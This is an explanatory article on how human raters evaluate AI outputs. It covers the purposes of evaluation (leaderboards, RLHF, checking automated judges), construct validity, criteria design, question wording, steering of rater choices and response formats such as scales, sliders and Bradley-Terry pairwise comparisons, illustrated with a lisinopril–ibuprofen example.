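# Human-computer interaction methods for human evaluation of AI outputs

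## What human evaluation measures and what interaction research adds

Human evaluation of AI outputs means having people judge what an AI system produces, such as a chatbot's answer, a summary, a translation or an image. Software alone can check some outputs, such as a sum or a program that has to pass tests. It is much worse at judging whether an explanation is clear or medical advice is safe to follow, so developers and researchers ask people. These raters may be paid crowdworkers, specialists or ordinary users. They follow a protocol that sets the instructions, the items and their order, how raters answer and how the answers are checked. The practice draws on natural language processing, which builds and tests systems that handle text, and human-computer interaction (HCI), which studies how people use computers and how screen design changes what they do.

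### What the judgements are for

One use of human evaluation is to rank systems. On Arena, a public website, visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the names only after the vote and does not count votes cast with the names showing. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model for paired comparisons, turns the votes into a score for each system. It puts the chance that system A beats system B at 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. Fitting the model finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. On 22 November 2026 Arena (2026) listed 9,241,799 votes on 427 models, with the leader at 1,527 points and the runner-up at 1,520. If those points follow the chess rating scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, a 7-point lead means winning about 51 votes in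 a hundred. When gaps are that small, even a slight influence on how raters vote can change the order.

Developers also use human judgements to train chatbots. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers collect comparisons between answers and use them to train a reward model, which predicts the answer people would prefer. They then adjust the chatbot towards outputs that the reward model scores highly, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's book on RLHF, points out that raters prefer an answer only relative to the alternative shown, and the two may both be wrong. Some early projects let raters answer on an eight-point scale, from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other, but kept only which answer won for training. The data are expensive (Lambert's example of a smaller contract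 is about $500,000), and the finished model can learn the raters' habits, such as a preference for long or heavily formatted answers.

The remaining use of human evaluation is to check automated judges, which are language models that score or compare outputs in place of people, at a fraction of the cost. Researchers have people judge some of the same outputs and see how closely the two sets of judgments match. This treats the human answers as the truth, but the human rater may be the one in error when the two disagree. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, criticizes this practice because human answers are an imperfect gold standard.

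### One judgement from start to finish

Suppose a patient who takes lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, asks two chatbots about taking ibuprofen for a sore back, and a rater has to choose between their answers. Answer A is long and neatly laid out. It covers doses and stretching exercises but never mentions lisinopril. Answer B is three sentences long and explains that the combination can raise blood pressure and strain the kidneys, so the patient should talk to a pharmacist first.

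Much depends on the criterion. A reader asked which answer is better may well pick A, but B has the stronger case if the question is which is safer. The response format then determines how much of the rater's judgement is recorded. A forced choice loses the fact that the rater thought A excellent apart from one omission, while scoring each answer or marking errors would keep some of it. The page can also affect the judgement, through which answer sits on the left, whether B's warning is visible without scrolling, and whether A's headings and bold type are displayed. Highlighted claims, a link to the drug's leaflet or a comment from another AI system might draw the rater's eye to the missing warning, or away from it. A pharmacist will probably notice the omission, but someone who has never heard of lisinopril probably won't. Finally, researchers must decide how many raters each pair needs,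 what to do when they disagree, and whether a split of 55 to 45 is meaningful.

*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 choices that at least 736 clinicians made between pairs of anonymous answers to clinical questions. The answers all came from models that newer ones have since overtaken. The clinicians also scored the answers from −2 to +2 on harmlessness, accuracy and other criteria, so each choice can be compared with the same clinician's safety scores. In the 5,168 comparisons with enough data, the chosen answer scored lower on harmlessness than the rejected one only 4.0% of the time. In about another 42%, the clinician rated the two answers equally harmless and chose on other grounds. Together, these make up the 46.0% of comparisons in which the chosen answer was rated no more harmless than the rejected one. In 19.8% of comparisons, the chosen answer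 had no advantage on any safety-related criterion.

Elhassan and colleagues tested how well different sets of features predicted the clinicians' choices, using a measure of fit on which 0 means no better than a model with no features. Differences in accuracy and harmlessness reached 0.551, differences in length, clarity and completeness reached 0.588, and all the features together reached 0.731, so the two sets overlap a good deal. The paper classes completeness as a surface feature, which is debatable in medicine, where a missing warning can be an answer's only fault. Individual clinicians rarely preferred the answer that they themselves had marked as more harmful. But when other qualities can decide a vote, it carries little information about safety, and a ranking built from such votes has the same limitation. The model that clinicians preferred most had failing harmlessness scores in 18.0%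 of its ratings, against 7.2% for the runner-up, though the models did not all face the same questions, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

### Construct, reliability and validity

In measurement terms, overall preference and clinical safety are different constructs. *Rating the Raters* (2026), which applies the theory of psychological tests to language models, defines a construct as the latent property that an evaluation is meant to measure, such as a model's helpfulness or the hatefulness of a comment. Researchers can't observe a latent property directly, so they infer it from things they can observe, such as many clicks on "A is better".

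Reliability is how far repeated measurements of the same thing agree, across raters or occasions. Validity is how far they capture the construct. If a person who weighs 70 kilograms steps on a bathroom scale five times and it reads 74 each time, the scale is perfectly reliable but wrong. Repeating the measurement would not reveal the error, but checking the scale with a known weight would.

Rating errors seldom affect all models equally, so they can change the models' ranking as well as their scores. If raters favor long answers, wordy models gain and terse ones lose, and collecting more votes only makes the wrong ranking look more certain. Validity also depends on the claim being made. As *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* notes, the same user satisfaction data can be a valid measure of perceived helpfulness and an invalid measure of factual accuracy.

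Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe measurement in four levels, which they adapt from political science. If researchers want to measure the safety of a medical answer, the background concept is everything people might mean by "safe". Researchers narrow this to an explicit definition, for instance that the answer contains no harmful advice and omits no warning that a pharmacist would give. They then build the instruments, which include the written guidelines for raters and the rule for combining their answers. Applying the instruments to a set of outputs yields the measurements. Separating the levels helps researchers find the source of a disagreement. Two teams with different results may disagree about what safety is, which patients and doctors can debate as well as engineers, or they may agree on the definition and differ only in their instruments.

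### What each field brings

Language-processing researchers evaluated generated text for decades before chatbots arrived. They built shared datasets and automatic metrics, many of which count the word sequences an output shares with a human-written reference, and they routinely tested those metrics against human ratings. They also distinguished intrinsic evaluation, which judges a text by itself, from extrinsic evaluation, which measures how the text affects people doing a task. For the ibuprofen question, an intrinsic study would rate the answers, while an extrinsic study would examine what readers then do about their back pain. Extrinsic studies cost more and are rarer. Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022), in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, cite an earlier count in which about 75% of published text-generation systems relied on intrinsic evaluation. They also surveyed twenty years of criticism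 and found that human evaluations vary widely and that poor documentation makes them hard to replicate. In their view, the usual methods are suited to picking the best of several models rather than establishing how good that model is.

HCI adds the controlled interface experiment, in which a researcher changes one feature of the page, such as whether it shows source links, randomly assigns raters to the versions and compares the results. It also adds usability testing, in which researchers watch what people do as well as ask what they think. The two can give different results. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which people preferred a two-level menu although they worked faster and made fewer errors with a one-level menu. Similarly, people may prefer one chatbot answer even when another would help them work faster or make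 fewer errors.

Other tools came to HCI from psychology and the social sciences. Psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive, offers ways to separate a rater's ability to detect errors from their readiness to report them. A rater who flags every answer as dangerous will catch all the dangerous ones without showing any ability to tell them from safe ones. Survey researchers know a lot about how the wording and order of questions affect the answers. Psychometrics, the theory of tests, can estimate each rater's severity and each item's difficulty, which a plain average mixes with the quality of the model.

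These methods need adapting because HCI experiments usually assume that a system behaves the same way for every participant, and a generative model may give two people different answers to the same question. In *Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab*, Park, Dillmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed four of their own laboratory studies, on in-car voice assistants and image tools for designers, and found it hard to tell whether a participant's difficulty came from the interface or from the model's output. One common remedy is to generate the outputs beforehand. Most rating studies already do this, since raters judge stored text, so the problem mainly affects studies in which raters hold a live conversation. Another difficulty is that few people have studied how small changes to an interface affect the person using it, which is why Lambert calls the design of interfaces for collecting preferences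 "more of an art than a science".

### How researchers evaluate in practice

The largest count is *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026), in which Yang, Feldhus and colleagues used language models to extract evaluation methods from 14,171 papers at four language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. They analysed the 3,334 papers on the thirty most common text-generation tasks. The share with any human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% over the period, while the share with an automated judge rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025. In a hand check of 110 papers, the extraction agreed with human readers about 90% of the time on human evaluation and 95% on automated judges, so the surge in automated judges is real. The fall in human evaluation is modest, and automated judges may not be its cause. With year, task and venue held constant, papers that used an automated judge were 1.28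 times as likely to include human evaluation as papers that did not.

Of the 679 papers that used an automated judge, only 254 checked it against human raters. In a subset of 70 papers that the team read by hand, judges matched raters moderately well on overall quality, but the median correlation for fluency and coherence was around 0.4 or lower. How well an automated judge can stand in for human raters evidently depends on the construct being measured.

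*SPHERE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examined fewer papers in more detail. It covered 39 papers describing systems that put a language model behind an interface, 21 from HCI venues and 18 from language processing venues. Extrinsic evaluation appeared in 20 of the 21 HCI papers and 10 of the 18 others, which fits each field's reputation. Neither field checked its measurements well. Only 5 of the 39 studies had more than 30 participants. One reported whether its questionnaire items measured the same thing, and none asked the same people again later to see whether their answers had changed, although such answers often do.

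Elangovan and colleagues, whose framework makes user experience one of six pillars of human evaluation, searched twenty years of language-processing papers with "human" and "eval" in the title. Only 16, under 7%, mentioned user experience or related terms in the title or abstract, though this is a crude test because a paper can use a method without naming it. Their sample of 19 papers from leading medical journals is more informative. Nine of these measured factual correctness or completeness with scales that record how strongly a rater agrees with a statement. Such scales measure the rater's impression of correctness, and good prose can improve that impression.

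### Fluent answers and unfamiliar subjects

Raters could once recognize weak models by their bad writing, but by 2026 that clue has mostly disappeared. Yang and colleagues found that dialogue researchers now ask raters about fluency far less often, probably because nearly every model would pass. Fluent text can also mislead raters, because people tend to believe what is easy to read. Elangovan and colleagues trace this tendency through several decades of psychology research. The questions have also moved into medicine, law and advanced science, where many raters cannot check the content and have little to judge except how it reads.

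In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had four physicians grade a language model's answers to patients' questions from an online medical service. The model was much weaker than current ones. Across three experiments, 300 lay participants read either a doctor's reply or an AI answer that the physicians had put in a high-accuracy or a low-accuracy group. Participants rated the low-accuracy answers, which included doubtful as well as plainly wrong ones, about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' replies. In the experiment on telling the two sources apart, participants were right between 50% and 53% of the time, which is close to chance. They rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5, whether they were right or wrong.

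## Choosing the criteria and wording the question

A question like "Is this a good answer?" lets raters judge an answer by how well it reads. Researchers can narrow the question before rating starts by defining what they want to measure, breaking it into smaller criteria, writing a rubric and trying it on a few raters. The trial usually leads them to revise the definition.

### From a construct to a question

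Even an explicit definition of a safe medical answer, such as no harmful advice and no missing warnings, combines several checks that a rater can't make in one step. For the patient on lisinopril, the sub-criteria might be whether the answer mentions the interaction with ibuprofen, whether it keeps to the dose on the label, and whether it tells the patient whom to ask. The rubric then describes what earns each score, ideally with borderline examples, such as an answer that only advises seeing a doctor before taking any new medicine. That is a generic warning that would fit any drug, so the rubric should specify whether it earns the point.

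In a pilot, a few raters might score twenty answers and explain their scores. The researchers then rewrite the instructions that caused disagreement and test the new version on different answers, since the raters have already discussed the first twenty.

Separate criteria also reduce how much raters have to remember. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues watched nine people grade each of a language model's outputs with a single thumbs up or down. Three found it hard to keep every criterion in mind and wanted a separate on-screen prompt for each one. Five distrusted their own grades on some criteria that software can check better, such as word count.

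A few lines in a rubric can decide which response scores higher. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a project on training models that handle images as well as text, has raters score helpfulness from 0 to 3 and ignore harm and moral responsibility, which keeps safety out of the helpfulness score. But its guidelines also give a 0 to responses that lack depth and detailed content. A three-sentence answer that warns about lisinopril could therefore score below a long one that omits the warning. More careful raters would not prevent this, because they would be applying the rubric correctly.

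Evaluators may not apply the criterion they are given. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this in automated judges, using 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a collection of health questions. The researchers kept each answer fixed and reversed the criterion, so that a pass should have become a fail. The verdict changed in only 16.8% of pairs with the model Gemma and 32.2% with LLaMA. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, and a few may have been faulty despite a manual check, but this is unlikely to explain why so few verdicts changed. A pilot could run the same test on people by giving some of them a reversed criterion and checking whether their scores reverse.

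### Three readings of "helpful"

Even attentive raters can apply the same word differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Suppose the patient with the sore back adds that the pain is keeping them awake and they are afraid of losing their job. The first rater would prefer an answer that explains how the two drugs affect the kidneys. The second would prefer one that acknowledges the fear and offers reassurance. The third would prefer one that tells the patient not to take ibuprofen tonight and to call a pharmacist in the morning.

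A question has measurement invariance if raters who see the same amount of the quality being measured in an answer should give it similar scores, whichever group they belong to. Suppose 60 of 100 raters take "helpful" to mean informative and 40 take it to mean actionable. If they compare an explanation with an instruction to call a pharmacist, the explanation wins by 60 votes to 40. In a new pool with the proportions reversed, the same explanation loses by 40 to 60. The ranking flips because the mix of interpretations changed.

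Asking the same people again would not reveal the problem, because a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" may give the same answers next month. Those answers reflect a real preference, but about a different construct from the one the researchers had in mind. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend differential item functioning analysis, which compares people who match on the construct as a whole and checks whether their group still predicts how they answer a particular question. They also recommend factor analysis across groups, which could show that helpfulness scores rise with accuracy scores in one group and with warmth scores in another. Both methods need several questions about each construct and some information about the raters, so a file of votes alone isn't enough. Researchers can also ask raters what they took the word to mean.

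How to respond to a disagreement depends on its cause. If raters understand "helpful" alike but want different things, a developer might adapt the model to different users. If they understand it differently, the question needs fixing, perhaps by asking separately about information, support and practical next steps. The three readings are examples and don't show how common each one is, so researchers who use the word should find out what their own raters take it to mean.

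### Whose judgement the answer represents

Clearer wording still leaves open whose standard a rater should apply. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. In the extension role, raters stand in for designers who lack the time to judge every output, so a designer who disagrees with them can overrule them. In the evidence role, raters give designers new information about the facts or about what a community thinks. In the authority role, raters help decide how the system should behave because they represent the people it affects, so designers have a reason to act on their verdict even when they disagree with it.

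Each role needs a different question and different raters. The table lists example wording from Coyne, with the tasks Coyne considers suitable.

| Role | Example of a question | Whom to recruit | Suitable task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | "Which best fits company policy?" | People likely to judge as the designers would | Tone and style |
| Evidence about facts | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | People with relevant knowledge | Whether a drug dose is correct |
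| Evidence about a community's views | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Offensiveness |
| Authority | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | A random, representative sample | Whether to take a stance on a political controversy |

Published projects have given raters different roles, often without naming them. OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is an example of extension. Its researchers wrote in 2022 that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened out most candidates who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. In a project of the same year, Anthropic's researchers mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, which Coyne classes as evidence. But OpenAI also told raters to make sure that outputs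 were helpful, truthful and harmless, without specifying by whose standard. One rater might answer as an employee and the next as a concerned citizen. Coyne suspects that this partly explains why raters often agree so little. This explanation is plausible but untested, and Coyne calls for experiments on how instructions affect raters.

Confusing the roles can also mislead the public. A company might select raters who agree with its staff, train them on the staff's examples and then present the result as what people want. *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth, 2026) examines OpenAI's public documents from 2017 onwards and describes RLHF as a mixture of survey research and content moderation. Raters are taught in advance how to interpret good behavior, so their answers partly reflect the company's rules. The paper finds that the practice has several weaknesses by the standards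 of survey research, including weak construct validity. Outsiders can seldom check for themselves. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collecting preferences requires highly detailed instructions, but as of 2026 no open model had been released with its complete human preference data.

Raters may not have real authority when the designer picks the questions. Coyne replies that organisations can create bodies that then act independently, as governments do with some agencies. This requires the designer to accept verdicts it dislikes, and Coyne concedes that designers seldom explicitly agree to that. Asking people to decide for a system may also change what they say. Treiman and colleagues found that people choose differently when they believe an AI system will learn from their choices. The same person may therefore respond differently to "Which answer do you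 prefer?" and "Which answer should the system give?"

### Who writes the criteria

Designers usually write the criteria, though they may know less than an expert about the subject and less than a user about what is confusing. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) compared criteria written by experts, lay people and language models. Five dietitians and five mathematics teachers wrote criteria for answers in their own field. Ten lay people who had seen a dietitian or had help with their studies also wrote criteria, as did five language models. Each wrote a first set after reading only the prompt, then revised or added to it after reading three outputs.

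For advice on breakfast cereal, one dietitian wanted products with less than 20% of the recommended daily limit for added sugar and at least 10% of the daily value for fiber and protein. A lay user wanted every ingredient and nutrition fact. A model's criterion was a detailed assessment of the added sugar, but this restates the task more than it sets a standard.

The counts show what each group overlooked. In the nutrition half, the lay users wrote no criteria about the safety of a diet, before or after they saw the outputs, while the dietitians averaged 1.2 before and 2.0 after. The dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was understandable until they had read some answers, and then averaged 4.2. These averages are rough because each group had only five people. Still, the omissions make sense, since users may not know which diets are dangerous, and experts may not notice jargon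 until they see it in an answer meant for a patient.

Sometimes the groups contradicted one another. A criterion that one model wrote after reading the outputs required answers to explain how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, a measure of how quickly food raises blood sugar, but a dietitian wanted the term left out. Teachers wanted a hint to stop after the first step, but a model's criteria also required the next steps. Combining everyone's criteria into one long list would leave raters to settle such conflicts.

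The models also tended to base new criteria on what the outputs already contained, whereas people often added a criterion because something was missing or wrong. A rubric drawn from flawed outputs can make their flaws count as normal. Szymanski and colleagues therefore suggest that experts and models write criteria before seeing any output, and that lay users add theirs while trying out the system. Experts would return to review the outputs if the budget allowed. The study used 2024 models with minimal instructions, so it is weak evidence about current models. It also did not test whether the combined criteria lead to better ratings.

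### Criteria that change during rating

People often work out their criteria only when they see bad outputs, which Shankar and colleagues called criteria drift. Their nine participants, all experienced programmers, used a tool named EvalGen to build automatic checks for a model that extracted the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. Five wanted new criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two at first rejected any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but later decided it was enough for most of the items to be proper nouns.

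Every participant in *Who Validates the Validators?* wanted a rule against hashtags, but they interpreted it differently. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant wanted the model to leave Nike out, while another wanted it to list Nike without the hash sign. EvalGen gave both the same check for the hash character, which matched only the second person's grades. The interface also made revision awkward, because participants could change their grades but had to wait for the current round to finish and start another to add a criterion. One participant twice gave an output a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier grades, which makes the data look more reliable but reflect the person's opinion less accurately.

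A study of nine programmers doing one small task cannot establish how common drift is. Szymanski and colleagues also found drift among dietitians, teachers and lay users, but the groups' criteria grew more alike after they had read the same outputs. For instance, after reading an answer that opened with a clear verdict on a cereal, a dietitian added a criterion that answers should open that way. People's criteria may drift partly because they are learning what matters and partly because they are adapting to whatever the models happened to write.

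People can also drift in how strictly they score while their priorities stay the same. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate AI-generated research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Both rounds included the same human-written idea, and the participants did not know it would return. Its average score rose by 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 10, but the 95% interval was −0.12 to 1.01, so there may have been no general shift. Individual scores were so noisy that a change of less than about 4.4 points could be chance rather than a change of mind. The weight that the researchers gave to originality, clarity and the other criteria stayed stable. The researchers had eight named criteria and long experience of judging ideas, which may be why they drifted less than people inventing rules for tweets.

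Zhang and colleagues also tuned an automated evaluator to the first round of ratings and used it to pick ideas for the second. The new ideas seemed better, but the gain vanished when the team subtracted each person's change in score on the repeated idea. That correction relies on one noisy score per person in each round, so the gain is doubtful but could still be real.

Researchers can handle drift by letting it happen early. Experts write criteria from the prompt alone, pilot raters revise them against a varied set of outputs, and the researchers then fix the wording and have raters rescore anything they scored under an older version. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which presents a scoring tool called Attune, adds that people need to compare a scale's levels to define them. To define a 4, they have to work out what the outputs scoring 4 have in common and how they differ from those scoring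 3.

### Steering how people choose

Two people can value the same things and still choose differently if one judges the results and the other judges the decisions. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether an interface can change how people turn their values into choices. They used a simple game with known scoring rules, so they could compare each participant's choices with what that participant was supposed to value.

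In the game, a delivery vehicle moves across a grid. Each move subtracts 1 point on plain road and 2 on brick. A coin adds 1 point and a roadblock subtracts 1 more. Reaching the destination adds 50 points, hitting a sheep subtracts 50, and either ends the game. Participants learned the rules by driving the vehicle, then compared pairs of short paths, mostly three moves long. A learning algorithm had to infer the scoring rules, known as the reward function, from the choices alone.

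To do so, the algorithm needs an assumption about how people choose. The partial-return model assumes that they compare the points collected along each path. The regret model assumes that they compare how far each path falls short of the best possible play. If S is the points collected on a path, V(start) is the most points available from its starting square and V(end) is the most still available from where it stops, then in a game without chance

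regret = V(start) − [S + V(end)].

Both models use the same curve as the Bradley-Terry model to turn the difference between two paths' scores into a probability. Under partial return, the probability of choosing path 1 over path 2 is 1/(1 + e^−(S₁ − S₂)). Under regret, it is 1/(1 + e^−(regret₂ − regret₁)).

Suppose the vehicle is six moves from its destination on plain road. Five moves cost 1 point each and the last earns 50, so the best possible total is 45. Path 1 goes three squares towards the destination. It scores −3 points and leaves 48 available, so its regret is 45 − (−3 + 48) = 0. Path 2 goes three squares the other way and ends on a coin. It scores −2 points but stops nine moves from the destination with 42 available, so its regret is 45 − (−2 + 42) = 5. If the points are used without rescaling, the partial-return model gives path 2 a 73% chance of being chosen, while the regret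 model gives path 1 more than 99%. If people choose by regret and the algorithm assumes partial return, it will assign points to squares on path 1 that don't have them.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways to bring people's choices closer to one model or the other. They displayed each path's points or regret, trained people to calculate one of these and choose by it, or changed only the question. Separate control groups received none of these interventions. In the table, a "better" reward function led to near-optimal play more often than the one learned from the control group's choices. The team judged this from graphs, without a significance test.

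| Intervention | Target model | Raters (steered/control) | Choices closer to the target? | Better reward function? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the statistic | Partial return | 39/42 | Yes | Yes |
| Show the statistic | Regret | 43/42 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people | Partial return | 10/10 | Yes | No, worse |
| Train people | Regret | 10/10 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people, then switch games | Partial return | 10/10 | Yes | Yes |
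| Train people, then switch games | Regret | 10/10 | No | Yes |
| Change the question | Partial return | 9/9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| Change the question | Regret | 9/9 | Not significantly | Yes |

Showing the statistic worked even though nobody told participants to use it. This result is a proof of concept, because a researcher who could display the true points would not need to learn them from people. The comparison of reward functions is also uneven. The control group judged 375 pairs in which one path ended the game early, while the partial-return group judged 1,173. Earlier work had found such pairs essential for learning under that model, so some of the apparent benefit may come from having more of them.

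Training is more practical, and it moved choices strongly towards both models. The trained groups also saw a different question from the control group, so the effect combines training with wording. Regret training led to better reward functions, but partial-return training led to worse ones, which the team attributes to the difficulty of recovering the scoring rules under the partial-return model. This result contradicts the paper's conclusion that all the training produced better reward functions.

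Participants in the transfer experiment learned a method in the delivery game and then judged paths in a new game about a spaceship, with different scoring rules. Partial-return training carried over to the new game, but regret training did not, and the regret-trained group's choices fitted the regret model slightly worse than the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, since working out regret takes effort and these participants reported more trouble concentrating and following the method. There was also less room to improve, because untrained people already chose largely by regret. The regret-trained group's choices still produced better reward functions, even though they did not agree more closely with the regret model as the team measured it.

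### What the question experiment shows

Changing the question takes the least work of the interventions and is the easiest to copy. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" The team instead asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage choices based on partial return, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage choices based on regret. The "immediate outcomes" question produced a small but statistically significant shift towards partial return. The "decision-making" question produced a smaller change that could easily be due to chance.

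The significance test makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Each group had only nine people. The team could not find a tenth person for the regret group who passed the comprehension checks, and searching longer risked a change in the pool of available participants. Across the three groups, the team excluded 33 of 60 people because they failed those checks or made a choice that suggested inattention, so the results describe people who understood the game well. The nine people in a group each judged 50 pairs, so the test compared 450 matched choices. One person's choices tend to resemble one another, so these hold less information than 450 independent choices would, and one or two unusual participants could affect the result a good deal.

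A follow-up with ten people per group added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random exit. Because a good decision can then end badly by chance, the regret model can differ from a second model, change in expected return, which counts the points collected and how promising the final position is. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people choose according to the second model. It did not do so significantly, but it significantly moved choices towards regret. The "decision-making" question again had no significant effect. Researchers evidently can't tell what effect a wording will have by reading it, so they have to test it on people.

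### Improving a measurement or dictating it

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that they changed only how people expressed their values, not the values themselves. This is reasonable in the game, since everyone had learned the same scoring rules and the team could test the learned reward function against those rules. But even in the game's training experiments, closer agreement with the target model was a poor predictor of success.

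No one knows the correct rules for scoring a chatbot's answers, so if a researcher changes "Which answer do you prefer?" to "Which answer is more informative?" and the votes shift, the new question may have removed an ambiguity or replaced the raters' priorities with the researcher's. Coyne's roles help to distinguish these cases. Raters who extend a designer's judgement should learn the designer's standard, so steering them is appropriate. Raters who give evidence about facts can reasonably be told to ignore tone and check the dose in a medical answer, provided that the instructions don't push them towards a particular verdict. But if the aim is to learn what a community thinks, or to let people decide, heavy steering defeats that aim. The published result should at least include the exact question, so that readers don't assume raters preferred the answer they judged more informative.

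The results also apply only partly to language models. Most preference data for chatbots compare single responses, for which the partial-return and regret models largely coincide, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge. They expect their methods to matter more when raters judge a long series of decisions. For example, if an AI agent guesses a file name correctly, the outcome is good but the decision to guess was bad, and raters may disagree about whether to reward it. If the question specified whether to judge the outcome or the decision, researchers would at least know which one raters were judging. It is uncertain whether a question can shift such judgements without training, because the effects were small in a game whose rules people had just learned.

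## Ratings, comparisons and error marking

After researchers decide what to ask raters, they have to choose how raters will respond. A rater who has read the two answers about ibuprofen and lisinopril could score each from 1 to 5, move a slider, pick the better one, or highlight where a warning should be. This choice can change how the same models rank.

### Labelled scales

On a labelled scale, the rater picks a point, for example from 1 ("unusable") to 5 ("excellent"), and researchers average the scores for each model. Averaging treats every step as equal, although the step from "unusable" to "poor" may matter more to a reader than the step from "good" to "excellent".

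Raters also use the points on a scale differently. If one rater's 3 is another's 4, a model whose outputs go to strict raters will look worse than it is. Having the same raters judge every model prevents this. Researchers can also convert each score to a z-score by subtracting that rater's average and dividing by the standard deviation of that rater's scores. If a lenient rater averages 4.2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a 4 from that rater has a z-score of −0.4. If a strict rater averages 2.5 with a standard deviation of 1, a 3 has a z-score of +0.5, so it ranks above the lenient rater's 4. The conversion misleads if a rater seems lenient only because they saw better answers.

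Raters with the same training can still disagree widely. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 graduate students in computer science scored chatbot responses from 1 to 5, with two students scoring each response. The two scores matched in 35.7% of cases, were one point apart in 36.3%, and were three or four points apart in 9.8%. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined, so some of this disagreement probably comes from the question rather than the scale.

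### Sliders

A slider lets the rater choose any value on a scale, usually from 0 to 100. WMT, an annual machine translation conference that ranks competing systems, adopted slider scoring in 2017 under the name Direct Assessment. The method is quick, and any bilingual person can use it.

Much of the extra precision of a slider is noise. In an English–Japanese trial in *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), two professional translators who scored the same translation with a slider differed by 15.9 points on average, even though they had marked its errors first. The team then limited scores to steps of 5, described what each range means, clarified the guidelines and made the tutorial more detailed. A score of 45 to 60, for example, now meant that the main ideas come across but the text needs substantial revision. After these changes, the average difference fell to 13.4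 points, and the time per passage rose from 151 to 167 seconds. The paper reports that the ranking of systems became more stable, but its figures show no gain (0.964 before, 0.962 after). Because the team made all the changes at once, the trial can't show how much the coarser steps helped.

*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) criticises slider scores on different grounds, arguing that they reward fluency more than accuracy. It points out that at WMT 2023 the human translation came first in only two of eight language pairs. This counts against sliders only if the human translations were the best, which is less certain now. In the *Contrastive ESA* trial, at least two AI systems outscored the professional translation under every layout tested.

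### Choosing between two outputs

In a pairwise comparison, the rater says which of two outputs is better, sometimes with the option of a tie. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone explained in 1927 how such choices can yield scores. Thurstone assumed that each item makes an impression whose strength varies from one occasion to the next around a typical value, and that people choose whichever item makes the stronger impression at that moment. If two items are close, the weaker one will often win. If they are far apart, it rarely will. The share of votes therefore indicates the distance between them. If the impressions follow a bell curve, then

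P(A beats B) = Φ((a − b)/s),

where a and b are the typical values, s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two impressions, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value.

The Bradley-Terry model, which Arena uses, replaces the bell curve with a similar curve that is easier to work with. Expressed as odds, its formula is

odds of A beating B = e^(a − b).

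Suppose A beats B 75% of the time, or odds of 3 to 1. The gap a − b is then the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.10. If B also beats C 75% of the time, b − c is 1.10 too, so a − c is 2.20. The odds of A beating C are therefore 3 × 3 = 9 to 1, and the model predicts that A wins 90% of the time. Thurstone's bell curve gives 91%.

This arithmetic lets a leaderboard rank two models that have never been compared directly. But the scores have no zero point. Adding 10 to every score leaves every prediction unchanged, so readers cannot tell from the scores whether the models are all good or all bad. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of synthetic speech in Indian languages, recovers some of this information by letting raters answer "both good" or "both bad". The researchers also redrew the votes at random 500 times and refitted the model each time to get a 95% interval for each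 system. They ranked one system above another only if its whole interval was above the other's.

The standard model also gives careless and careful raters' votes equal weight. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) warns that unreliable raters can distort the scores, and proposes a version of the model that reduces their influence without discarding all their votes.

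### Circular preferences

The prediction of 90% depends on the assumption that one number per model can explain all the votes. Suppose raters split evenly among the three readings of "helpful". Those who want information rank three answers A, B, C; those who want support rank them B, C, A; and those who want practical steps rank them C, A, B. Every rater is consistent, yet A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with two thirds of the votes.

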